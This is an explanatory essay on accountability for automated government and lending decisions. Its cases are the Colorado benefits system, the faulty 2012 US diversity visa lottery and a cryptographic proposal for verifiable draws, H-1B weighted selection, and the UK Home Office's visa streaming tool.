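# Accountability for automated decisions on visas, votes and credit: where oversight rules made for people fail when software decides

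## How human decision-makers are held to account, and what software changes

Governments and companies now use software to make many decisions that officials and clerks used to make, such as who gets a visa, how many votes a candidate received and whether a bank will lend. Most of the rules that require decision-makers to give reasons, keep files and hear appeals are older than the software and were written for human decision-makers. Accountability for automated decisions is the study of how well these rules still work and what could replace them where they do not.

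In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost anything good. Mark Bovens proposed a narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be punishments, since ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish and still obtain redress. But Bovens argues that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information without commitment. Openness alone is therefore not enough, since a published document may help a forum but does not oblige anyone in particular to read it, ask about it or judge it.

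The actor in this scheme is a person or an organisation. A program cannot be the actor because penalties have no effect on it. The consulate, election board or lender that runs the program must therefore still explain the decisions, but it may not be able to.

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an election that software makes, or largely fixes before a person signs it. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of American government systems, Danielle Keats Citron separates fully automated programs from mixed ones. One fully automated program compares school enrolment lists with lists of families on public benefits and registers the matching children for free lunches. In mixed systems in Colorado and Texas, a caseworker reviewed the program's recommendation on benefits and issued the final decision. Citron found the same problems in both kinds. Sometimes the design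 of a form decides the outcome. Applicants for public assistance in Florida had to use an online form, and in 2005 its menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but the form prevented them from doing so, and caseworkers could not override it.

### Tools made for overseeing people

Accountability for human decision-makers relies mainly on seven tools. Each depends on an assumption about the decision-maker that usually goes unstated.

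| Tool | What it offers someone who contests a decision | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Something specific to dispute | The decider knows the reasons |
| Case record | The facts and the rule as they stood at the time | The file reflects how the decision really came about |
| Appeal | A second decider who looks again | Errors in different cases are largely independent, so correcting them one at a time is enough |
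| Questioning under oath | A witness who must answer truthfully | Somebody who took part understands the decision |
| Proof of intent | A way to tell prejudice or fraud from an honest mistake | The decider had a motive, and it left evidence |
| Personal sanction | A decider with a reason to take care | The person who pays could have decided otherwise |
| Observers from rival parties | Opponents who can object on the spot | The steps that matter happen in plain sight |

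Oversight rules made for people also rest on two broader assumptions, that an office applies the rule it announces and that discretion can fill gaps in the law. Florida's statute on cash assistance, for example, can stay short because a person will interpret it. It limits how long someone can receive assistance but allows an extension for "hardship", and a caseworker decides after a telephone interview whether the applicant's circumstances qualify.

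Accountability tools have never worked perfectly on people either. American courts have long been reluctant to inquire into officials' motives. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court presumed that decision-makers were people of "conscience and intellectual discipline" and declined to examine an administrator's convictions on policy. Proof of intent was already a weak check on officials before computers, so it would be unfair to blame software for that weakness.

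### Citron's warning

Errors are also less independent when software decides. Two tired caseworkers will usually make different mistakes, but a wrong line of code repeats the same mistake in every case it touches. Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which went live in September 2004 and decided who could get food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. By April 2007 its programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with a national rate of 5.5%.

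Those percentages also show that the older process made mistakes. Both the number of mistakes and the way they arose had changed, and appeals are badly suited to finding one faulty rule behind thousands of cases. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Hiring an expert to analyze the program would cost far more than one claimant's food stamps are worth, even if the expert's findings would correct thousands of other cases. Citron wants courts to include those other cases when they weigh the benefit.

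US administrative law has separate procedures for individual cases and general rules: a person is owed notice and a hearing when an agency rules on their case, and the public gets a chance to comment when it makes a general rule. Her larger argument is that programmers who translate a policy into code often change it, usually without meaning to, and so make general rules that nobody has debated. The program then applies those rules to individuals without telling them why.

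Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless despite the short stay with a relative, and that status can raise her food stamp allowance. Suppose the Colorado program does not classify her as homeless. The caseworker may have misreported the stay, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes people who stay with relatives. The cause may even be the answer to whether she was a "beggar", a question the program actually put to caseworkers although no law required it. A factual mistake would entitle her to a hearing, while an unlawful new rule should have gone out for public comment. Because the system kept no log of its steps, she cannot find out which remedy to ask for.

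Citron's first proposal is an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each small step in a decision. Hearing officers should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and should explain in detail how far they relied on that answer. Agencies should leave decisions that call for weighing circumstances to people, and vendors should publish their source code. *The Scored Society* (2014), which Citron wrote with Frank Pasquale, calls for safeguards on systems that score people as well. Regulators should be able to test these systems, and individuals should be able to challenge scores that miscategorise them. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article with Ryan Calo, argues that an agency should adopt such tools only where they strengthen its legitimacy.

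### The case for designing accountability in

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, accepted much of this account of the problem but disagreed about the remedy. Their paper, *Accountable Algorithms*, opens with a list of decisions that have passed from people to computers, including counting votes, approving loans and credit cards, and granting visas. They argue that the tools for overseeing such decisions were developed for human decision-makers and often fail when applied to computers. Disclosing source code, in their view, is often unnecessary and often insufficient. They recommend designing systems from the start to leave evidence that a court or a sceptical applicant can check afterwards.

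The minimum they ask for is procedural regularity, meaning that every case falls under the same rule and that somebody fixed the rule before the cases were known. In their fuller statement it has four parts:

- the same policy produced every decision;
- the office settled and recorded that policy before it knew whom the policy would affect;
- anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
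- no interested party controls any random choice.

"Accountable Algorithms" takes the US diversity visa lottery as its worked example and redesigns it with cryptography so that outsiders can check the draw while private data stay private. The paper acknowledges that applying a rule consistently guarantees little, because the rule itself may be foolish or unjust.

Even this minimum is harder to meet with some kinds of software than others. In a fixed program, a programmer has written out the rule. Examples are a script that draws lottery winners and a tabulator that adds up marks on ballots, and Colorado's benefits system was another. Somebody with the code, the inputs and enough patience can trace how such a program reached its result, so the reasons exist even if the office failed to keep them.

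A machine-learned model gets its decision rule from past data. A lender might supply records of old loans, and a training procedure would search them for combinations of facts that tended to precede default. The system's code shows how it learns, but not the rule it learned. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) contrasts this with older statistics, where an analyst chose the variables and could point to the weight of each. Learning algorithms find their own patterns and do not usually attribute the result to particular variables. This undermines the assumption that the decider knows the reasons, because there may be no reason that could be stated in a letter to a refused applicant. Someone can still be questioned, though, because fielding a system that nobody can interpret is itself a design choice, as Kroll and colleagues point out.

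### Why publishing the code is not enough

There are four arguments against relying on disclosure. The most obvious is that some information needs to stay secret. If a tax authority published the signs of cheating it looks for, tax cheats would stop showing them. Lenders' formulas contain trade secrets, and the inputs are often other people's financial records, which the law may forbid lenders to release.

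People who read code also miss flaws. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming error in software that anyone could inspect, yet it went unnoticed for two years. The same code can also behave differently with another version of the software it depends on, or at another time of day. Checking code has a theoretical limit too, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. It is still possible to prove things about a single program written with proof in mind, which is a large part of why Kroll and colleagues put so much weight on design.

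Randomness makes a lottery run by software hard to check, even if the office publishes the code, the list of entrants, details of the machine and the winners. An honest program would pick different winners if it were run again, so a rerun can't confirm the result. A dishonest operator could have run the program a thousand times and kept a draw that a friend won. This is much easier with software than with balls in a tumbler, because a computer can run thousands or millions of draws in minutes.

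Finally, systems change. Engineers revise them, and some learned models update themselves after every decision, which makes any disclosed version obsolete on arrival.

A person who has read the published rule still has no proof that the office applied it to their case. Checking this for a human decision requires a witness and a file. A program's log is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an ordinary computer file that someone with access can rewrite.

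### What testing from outside can and cannot find

An outsider without access to the code can still audit software by feeding in cases and comparing the results. The method has a good record with human decision-makers, and it doesn't require them to admit anything. In a study published in 1991, Ian Ayres found that car dealers offered worse prices to women and minority buyers than to white men who bargained in the same way.

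Software is hard to test this way because it can have too many possible inputs. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, and testing one set reveals little about another that differs slightly. Testing also reveals little about causes. If a program treats two similar applicants differently, it may contain a special rule for one of them, they may fall on either side of a reasonable cutoff, or the program may be too sensitive to small differences. Kroll and colleagues cite an experiment on online advertising in which changing a user's stated gender changed the job advertisements shown. The experimenters could show that the setting caused the change, but could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result would hold beyond their own data.

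A Spanish case suggests that disclosure and outside scrutiny can do more than this account allows, at least for fixed rules. Government software called BOSCO decides which households get an electricity discount meant for the poor. In 2019 the transparency foundation Civio, working without the source code, revealed errors in BOSCO that had kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the state to hand over the code, a ruling that Wisner Glusko (2025) calls a turning point. The judges held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy, according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025).

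So finding the first faults did not require the code, as *Accountable Algorithms* would predict. Civio now wants the code so it can look for others. This is reasonable for a program that checks applicants against a list of legal conditions, but reading the code would be much less likely to reveal faults in a learned model. The fight for the code took seven years. In August 2026, Vink reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests based on the judgment, aimed at social security and public employment services, among others.

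### Vague laws and exact programs

Legislators often write vaguely on purpose. A majority may agree on a general phrase but not on the details, or the drafters may doubt they can foresee every situation. Judges and agencies then settle the meaning as disputes come up. But a program needs an instruction for every case from its first day, before any dispute has come up, so whoever writes the code has to decide what the law left open.

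In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues argue that programmers are the wrong people to decide how to interpret a rule, because their choices affect everyone at once, they don't answer to voters, and they seldom know the policy field. Citron gives an example of a rule that programmers may be tempted to simplify. Federal law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. The limit is easier to code than the exceptions, so a programmer may be tempted to leave some out. Once a programmer has chosen an interpretation, the software applies it for as long as the agency uses the software, even if circumstances change. *Accountable Algorithms* recommends that agencies publish guidance for developers and give programs expiry dates that force a review, though it concedes that expiry dates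 do not always lead to real reconsideration.

Coglianese sees an advantage in having to state a learning algorithm's goal in mathematical terms, because this could push legislatures to say more clearly what they want. It might, but when a law is vague because its supporters disagreed, a programmer's need for a precise goal does not resolve their disagreement.

### The possibility that the old rules are good enough

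Coglianese mainly argues that US administrative law can already accommodate automation, because it has never required exhaustive reasons. An official who penalises a food company for storing perishables too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. By the same logic, an agency could describe its algorithm's type and objective, then show through validation that the results are at least as good as those of the existing process. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, likewise argue that explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning can satisfy the law.

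The comparison with measuring instruments is strongest where an independent check exists. A second thermometer can be used to check the first, but a lender cannot check a credit score's prediction of default for the people it refused, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. Validation also concerns overall results, while a refused applicant is asking about one decision. Even so, the argument supports a sensible requirement that anyone who says software has made an old rule unworkable should show that somebody tried to follow it.

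The failures in Colorado do not clearly pass that test. Federal law already required notice to people who were about to lose benefits. The designers of the Colorado and Texas systems could have included audit trails but chose not to. Administrators took years to remove the unlawful limits on cancer patients, even after newspapers reported them. Computers made none of this inevitable, and a careless agency with paper files might have done as badly, though more slowly.

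Any failure therefore raises factual questions before legal ones: which rule was in force, whether people followed it, and whether following it would have revealed the error. If following the rule would have revealed the error, the remedy is enforcement, and a new law about algorithms adds little. If people followed the rule and the error still went through, the rule depended on something that is true of human decision-makers but not of the software.

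## The US visa lottery of 2012: a draw that was not random, and how a draw could prove itself fair

The US diversity visa lottery offers about 50,000 immigrant visas each year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The statute requires the State Department to issue them "strictly in a random order", and nobody disputes what that means. The lottery received almost 15 million entries for fiscal year 2012. The department draws about 100,000 winners, twice as many as there are visas, because many of them drop out or fail later checks.

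*Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the appeals court ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes the three steps that a regulation sets for the draw. First, each online entry gets a number within its world region, roughly in order of arrival. Next, a computer puts each region's numbers into random order, using "standard computer software for that purpose". The department then works down each regional list until it has filled the region's quota. Only the second step is random, and it did not happen in the 2012 lottery.

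### A new program for a job already done

For years the department had successfully shuffled the entries with a commercial statistics package. In November 2010 managers at its Office of Consular Systems and Technology, which ran the visa computers, decided not to use the package and asked a contractor to write a replacement, which had a coding error. The department's deputy inspector general investigated the failure the following summer. *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011) blamed it mainly on testing.

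The contractor tested whether each region had the right quota and whether the total number of winners was correct. A list sorted by time of arrival passes both tests, just as a shuffled list does. Nobody seems to have checked whether the order of the entries had changed, although a test with a few hundred numbered dummy entries would have shown this in minutes.

The same company wrote the program, tested it and put it into service. The office did not involve its independent validation team, the Visa Office or the contractor that ran the old package. Senior staff at the Visa Office learned of the change only after the draw had failed. The contractor was preparing the old package for the 2012 draw and heard about the replacement when it was time to run the selection.

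IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, complained that the inspector general did not clearly explain why the office dropped a working package. Geisel does mention that the managers wanted to centralize all the entry data because they thought the old stand-alone system let unqualified people get visas without security checks. They misunderstood how their department issues visas. Consular officers never used the selection database to issue them, and they screened lottery winners in the same system as other immigrants abroad, so this concern, if it was the motive, did not justify dropping the package.

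The managers also changed the selection program too late. Procedural regularity, the minimum standard that Kroll and colleagues propose, requires an office to fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. Registration ran from 5 October to 3 November 2010, and the managers made the change in the last days at the earliest, when the office already had millions of entries, most of the total. There is no sign that they wanted to favour anyone.

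### How unlikely the result was

In May 2011 the State Department said that over 90 percent of the winners had applied on the first two days of registration. Geisel put the share at 98 percent, as did the former head of the technology office in a sworn statement. Nobody has explained the difference. The lower figure came out within days of the discovery, so it may have been a cautious first statement.

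If entries arrived evenly over thirty days, the first two days would account for one fifteenth of them, and a fair draw of 100,000 winners should take about 6,700 from those two days, give or take a couple of hundred. The 2012 draw took about 98,000 from them. Ten winners who found that they had all applied in the first two days would have had reason for alarm, since the chance of that in a fair draw is (1/15)¹⁰, or about one in 577 billion.

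The Chernoff bound, a standard formula for the chance of extreme results, puts the probability of 90 percent or more across the whole draw at less than one in a number with 92,000 zeros. For 98 percent, that number has about 111,000 zeros, so it makes no difference which of the official figures is right.

Entries do not arrive evenly, and the first days may well be busy. But even if half of all entries had come in on those two days, twenty fairly drawn winners would all be early applicants only about once in a million draws. A fair draw would be expected to take 98 percent of its winners from those two days only if about 14.4 million of the 14.7 million entries had arrived then.

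### How the fault came out, and why the winners lost in court

The results went online on 1 May 2011. About 1.9 million people looked them up in the next few days, according to CBS News' *Computer glitch forces redo of U.S. visa lottery*, and the site listed roughly 22,000 of them as winners. People then complained that almost all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October. The State Department took the page down on 5 May and voided the results on 13 May. It said it would draw again from the same entries and publish the new winners in July.

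Applicants could spot the fault because it depended on the day they had applied, which they knew. If the program had instead favoured entries stored on one hard drive, they could not have noticed, because they did not know where their entries were stored.

Ilya Smirnov, one of the 22,000, sued on 16 June on behalf of them all. He asked the court to make the department honour the first draw and to bar it from holding a second. The district court dismissed the case on 14 July, and the new results came out the next day. Most of the plaintiffs had not won again. With roughly one winner for every 147 entries, only about 150 of the 22,000 could have expected to win the second draw.

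On appeal, the plaintiffs challenged the department's account of the error. Kirit Amin, the former head of the technology office, had sworn that the new program took entries in the order they were stored on the hard drives, which was nearly the order of arrival. When entries came in very fast, the database sometimes stored one away from the others, leaving a gap that it later filled with a newer entry. According to Amin, this was how the 2 percent of winners who applied after 6 October had been selected.

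Smirnov replied that some regions should have filled their quotas on 5 October, so nobody from those regions who applied on the 6th should have won. The argument had some merit, since 100,000 entries would have arrived within about five hours at an even rate. But a region that had not filled its quota on the 5th could have filled the rest on the 6th, and the D.C. Circuit called the argument "little more than guesswork".

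Smirnov could only offer guesses, because the department had the program and the entries. The judges relied on two sworn statements from Amin, who had led the office at fault. Amin's account was very probably true. It fits the dates, and it fits the inspector general's finding that the program had picked several members of the same families, who may well have applied one after another. But the judgment does not mention any outsider running the program to check the account.

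The plaintiffs' other argument was estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement others have relied on. Estoppel against the US government requires "affirmative misconduct", and the court saw negligence at most. It added that giving the places back to the winners of the first draw would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second. The result is hard to dispute, because the department had promised everyone within a region an equal chance whatever day they applied, and the first draw gave people who applied after 6 October almost no chance.

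### Rules that the office did not follow

The statute and the regulation required a random order, and the State Department's own manual set out how to develop and test software. An inspection in May 2011 had already criticised the technology office for ignoring such standards. Nothing about software made this error hard to find, and an office that followed the manual would probably have caught it. The regulation's phrase "standard computer software" arguably ruled out the new program from the start, since it was a contractor's one-off, although neither Geisel nor the court discussed the phrase.

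When the inspectors came, the technology office had not written an account of what went wrong and could not show them a plan for future lotteries. Its managers said they were unsure which office was responsible for the lottery. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain itself to a forum, and here the department had trouble identifying the actor. Amin stopped serving as director on 5 October 2011, and the inspector general did not say why.

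The manual guards against carelessness, but it would do much less to stop an insider from cheating, and it gives people outside the department nothing to check. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs draws for American state lotteries, who installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used it to buy winning tickets. A visa official who added ten friends to an otherwise random list of 100,000 would leave no pattern for applicants to notice.

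Even an honest draw can be distrusted. Some applicants suspect that the US government picks people it likes, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who take a visa as proof of secret collaboration. These winners need evidence that the draw was random, strong enough to convince someone hostile to the State Department.

### Sealing the program and the entries

As far as Kroll and colleagues could tell in 2017, the lottery software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so not even the department could repeat a draw. The department also cannot simply publish the list of entrants, because many of them do not want anyone to know that they applied. Publishing record numbers instead of names would not help much, because an operator could decide after the draw whose number had won.

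Their redesign starts with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes that everyone can keep a copy of. A program computes a short code from a file and a long random value called the opening key. The code is a few hundred bytes at most, however large the file is. The office publishes the code, for example in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Nobody can work out the file from the code. If the office later releases the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the code matches. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different code, and no practical computer could find another file and key that fit the old one.

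The opening key matters most when the secret is short. If the department sealed a number between 0 and 119 without a key, an outsider could compute the code for each of the 120 numbers and see which one matched.

The second ingredient is a random seed, a recorded starting number from which the program computes all its "random" choices. The same program with the same entries and the same seed always gives the same winners, so the draw can be repeated. This also allows whoever controls the seed to determine who wins.

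Kroll and colleagues consider several sources for a seed and fully trust none of them. Someone can load dice, or chill a few ping-pong balls and pick them out by touch. The US standards institute NIST publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because NIST once standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency very probably had a back door. It is safest to combine numbers from parties who distrust one another. Election officials also need such a seed when they pick ballots for an audit.

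### A draw with five applicants

For example, in a lottery with two visas and five applicants (Amina, Bruno, Chen, Dalia and Emeka), there are 120 possible orders of the applicants. An alphabetical list of these orders runs from Amina-Bruno-Chen-Dalia-Emeka, numbered 0, to the exact reverse, numbered 119. The seed will be one of these numbers, and the first two people in the matching order win.

1. Before registration opens, the department publishes a commitment to its program and another to a secret number of its own, 47.
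2. The five apply. When registration closes, the department puts their names in alphabetical order and publishes a commitment to the list.
3. A charity announces a number, 101. Then a machine with numbered balls, run in public, produces 24.
4. The department opens its envelope and shows the 47. Everybody can add up the three numbers, which make 172, and subtract 120 to get back into range. The seed is 52.
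5. Order number 52 is Chen, Amina, Emeka, Bruno, Dalia. Chen and Amina win.

The seed is fair as long as at least one of the numbers used to make it is chosen at random. Even if the department and the charity had colluded in choosing 47 and 101, a fair ball machine would still make each of the 120 seeds equally likely. A real lottery needs a far longer seed, which a cryptographic program expands into the millions of choices needed to order 15 million entries.

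Suppose the operator wants Dalia to win and there is no sealed number, charity or ball machine. Dalia wins if she comes first or second, which happens in 48 of the 120 possible orders. The operator can rerun the program until she wins, which takes two or three attempts on average, and the chance that she wins within ten is more than 99%. The operator then publishes the last run and deletes the others. If we ignore the regional quotas, a favourite in the real lottery would win about once in 147 runs, and two favourites would both win about once in 21,600 runs, which a computer could still do quickly.

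The order of the steps prevents less obvious tricks. If the department could choose its number last, it would see that the other two add up to 125, which counts as 5, and would choose 70. That would make the seed 75 and put Dalia first, since she heads every order from 72 to 95. If the department could still rearrange the list after learning that the seed was 52, it would put Dalia in Amina's place at the top.

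But making a commitment doesn't force the department to open it. The department might work out what the seed would be and then say that it had lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then punish the department and assume the worst, much as courts do with a litigant who destroys evidence. That may deter the department. But whether the draw starts again or goes ahead without the department's number, the department can still choose between two results by refusing to open its commitment. It would be safer for someone else to hold a copy of the key from the beginning.

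### Proving the result without showing the names

So far the public knows the seed, but an applicant who lost, like Bruno, can't see the list or the program and has to trust the department about both. The last part of the redesign is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

In a textbook example, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. You can always tell. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and you would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers your friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

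The statement about the lottery is more complicated. The department has already published separate commitments to the program, the list of entries and the results. The department now proves that the sealed program, run on the sealed list with seed 52, gives the sealed results. Bruno can check this proof with his own software without learning who the other four applicants were. If a court later orders the department to open the envelopes, the judge can see whether the program and list it hands over are the ones it sealed.

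The visa lottery may not need all of this machinery. Its rule is public, so the department could publish the code. If it also sealed the list of entries and drew the random seed in public, an inspector general could rerun the draw in private and report whether the winners matched. This would need fewer resources, be easier to explain, and stop the operator from repeating the draw until it got the results it wanted. But the public would have to trust the inspector, who works for the same government. That may satisfy an American court, but probably not a winner's neighbours who think the US government chose him. Kroll and colleagues admit that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and they leave the full technical analysis of a lottery with millions of entries to others.

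### What the proof leaves open

The faulty program of 2012 would have passed this check. Suppose the department seals a program that ignores the seed and takes names from the top of the list. In the small draw, it picks Amina and Bruno whatever the seed is. The proof correctly shows that the sealed program picked them, but it doesn't show that the draw was fair to the other three.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this. Their design still needs an oversight body to compare the sealed code with the statute, and they want the department to write the code in a way that makes the comparison easy. Such a body might not have been more careful than the technology office.

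The redesign would still have helped in the 2012 lottery. A commitment published before registration opened on 5 October 2010 would have covered the old program, which worked, because the managers had not yet decided to replace it. They would then have had to keep it or announce the switch publicly. A recorded seed also makes the crudest errors easy to find. An auditor can run the program with two different seeds, and if the winners are the same, the program isn't shuffling.

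That test would miss subtler errors. To shuffle a list properly, a program goes through it and swaps each entry with one picked at random from those it has not yet placed. Programmers sometimes mistakenly let it pick from the whole list every time. With three applicants, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders. As 27 is not divisible by six, some orders must come up more often than others. The list still looks shuffled and changes with every seed, so finding the bias would take a careful reading of the code or a long series of test runs. Physical draws can be biased too. The 1969 lottery that drafted American men by birthday favoured some months over others. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification, could rule out errors like the faulty shuffle if the specification is right.

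Invented entries are a harder problem, because the proof covers the list the department sealed, and the department may have added people who do not exist. If it adds two invented names to the five real ones, the chance that at least one of the two visas goes to an invented person is 22 in 42, slightly more than half. The department can then give that visa to anyone it likes. In a lottery the size of the 2012 one, about 150 invented entries would win one place on average.

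Leaving out a real applicant is riskier for the department than adding an invented one. The department could seal each entry separately and give each applicant the key to their own, so that anyone whose entry was missing could complain, but an invented applicant would prompt no such complaint. Kroll and colleagues call ruling out invented applicants technically nontrivial and point to research on electronic voting, where officials must likewise show that they counted no ballots from voters who do not exist.

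### The US visa draws in 2026

For now there is no diversity visa draw to check. In November 2025 the State Department said it was changing the entry process and would announce a registration date for the 2027 lottery "as soon as practicable". In December it suspended the issuing of diversity visas.

In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington held that the government had given no reasoned explanation for refusing the diversity visas (Law360, *Trump Diversity Visa Freeze Lacked Basis, Judge Says*). Days later a judge in California temporarily set aside three policies behind the freeze (Law360, *Judge Temporarily Nixes 'Arbitrary' Pauses On Diversity Visas*). The department then suspended all diversity visas again, this time to review its screening procedures (Hindustan Times, *US halts diversity immigrant visa issuance worldwide*, 2026).

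The lottery itself faces separate lawsuits. Red Eagle Law, an immigration law firm, sued the department, and on 14 October a district court ordered it to open registration by 1 November. An appeals court suspended the order on 29 October. The judges wrote that they did "not endorse" the failure to open registration, but thought the firm was probably not among those the statute protects, as Rahman reported in *Green Card Update* (2026). Registration had still not opened on 1 November, when a Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who wants to enter the lottery himself also sued, according to Rahman's follow-up *Green card update* (2026). Congress may settle the matter first, since a bill introduced in October would end the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Court Sets DV-2027 Registration Dates as Lawmaker Seeks Lottery Repeal* (2026).

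The judges in August could ask for reasons because officials had made a policy and had to explain it. In a dispute about whether a draw was fair, they would be in roughly the same position as the D.C. Circuit in 2012, relying on sworn statements from the people who ran the draw.

The H-1B visa, for skilled workers with an American employer, also depends on a draw. Congress caps new H-1B workers at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 with advanced American degrees, and employers usually want more. Since 2024 the draw had counted each worker once, however many employers registered them, so that all would have the same chance. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced these equal chances with ones weighted by wage from 27 February 2026. Jobs are now sorted into four wage levels, and workers at the highest level are entered four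 times, those at the next level three times, those at the one below twice, and those at the lowest once. The immigration service has since run the first weighted draw and reached the cap for fiscal year 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026).

The rule's summary of the new process gives the weights but mentions no sealed program, public seed or proof. Outsiders can see how many workers each employer registered. *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 759 registrations for Infosys and 284 for Tata Consultancy Services for 2027. These counts of lottery entries don't show how the program chose among them.

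Figures for each wage level, before and after the draw, would allow a rough check. A worker with four entries is less than four times as likely to win as a worker with one, because the draw counts each person only once. If a single entry has a 20 percent chance in a large pool, a worker with four entries loses only when all four lose, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The success rates for the four levels should therefore be close to 20, 36, 49 and 59 percent. Rates far from any such pattern would reveal a program that ignored the weights, but the check would not detect an operator who repeated the draw until a particular worker won.

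## The UK visa sorting tool: an officer decides after software has graded the applicant

The program in the American lottery chose the winners itself. In Britain, from 2015 to 2020, software graded visa applicants and an officer then decided. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has always said that the officer alone made the decision.

The department processed about 2.9 million applications from abroad in 2015/16, more than three quarters of them for short visits. It was also closing visa offices overseas and moving their work to a few large centres, such as the one in Croydon in south London. To manage the volume, it sorted applications by risk with a program called the streaming tool.

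### Red, amber and green

David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose reports go to Parliament, described an early version of the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). The tool worked through a series of yes-or-no questions about each application, then rated it green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. The Home Office defined high risk as a greater likelihood of refusal, so the rating predicted what an officer would decide, and only indirectly what the applicant would do in Britain.

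By 2018 the department was using a third version of the tool, which Bolt (2020) describes in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* as an Access database, which is ordinary office software. It gave each application a score based on the applicant's nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel. It also used a year of data on "immigration harm", meaning breaches of immigration law that the department had linked to similar applicants.

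The department kept a list of suspect nationalities whose applicants automatically got a red grade, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The inspectors describe staff choosing the factors and updating the scores with new enforcement data every quarter, so somebody in the department could have explained any grade. That process is simpler than reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself by trial and error, though the blog compares the two.

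Nobody explained the grades to applicants. David Bolt, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, asked the Home Office to make the tool less mysterious. The department replied that "unscrupulous parties" might exploit the information, and Bolt accepted that it was right to be wary. The exact scores may need to stay secret, as do the signs a tax authority uses to detect cheating, but the risk of exploitation is a weaker reason for hiding how much nationality counted.

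### What a grade changed

The grade determined how many applications an officer had to decide in a day. Bolt's 2017 inspection gives these targets for visit visas at Croydon and the results for January and February of that year. The last column is based on a working day of seven and a half hours.

| Grade | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 6 minutes |
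| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 18 minutes |

Red applications made up 27 percent of the total and about 74 percent of the refusals. The pattern was similar two years later, in August 2019, when managers told Bolt they were granting 99.5 percent of green applications from African visitors and 55 percent of red ones. Accounts of the case sometimes mix the two sets of figures. UK Human Rights Blog, for example, pairs a 99.5 percent success rate for green, which matches the 2019 figure, with the 2017 Croydon rate for red.

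Taking more time over red applications is not unfair in itself. An officer can use the extra time to telephone an employer and confirm that the applicant has a job to go back to. On his 2019 visit, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence on income, work and the purpose of the trip.

The rules on approval are harder to defend. By 2019 an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one when no extra checks or adverse information had come in. Refusing a red application or granting a green one needed no such approval, so it was always quicker to agree with the software. Managers therefore spent their time on cases where an officer had departed from the grade. In the two months covered by the table there were more than 3,600 of these, and Croydon had five managers to review them. If an officer wrongly refused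 someone because of a red grade, a manager was much less likely to review the decision.

### Did the grade change the decision?

The gap between 4 and 51 percent doesn't show that the tool influenced officers. If the tool was good at picking out weak applications, officers would have refused most of them anyway. The gap would look the same if officers refused people because they saw the word "red", and both may have happened.

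In 2017, Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. He warned that the tool risked becoming "a de facto decision-making tool". UK Human Rights Blog overstates this by reporting it as a finding that the tool had become one. Managers told Bolt's inspectors that the grade was only a guide, but they appeared to use it to justify particular decisions when the inspectors disputed them. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that a manager told inspectors, after the tool had gone, that "red was refuse and green was issue".

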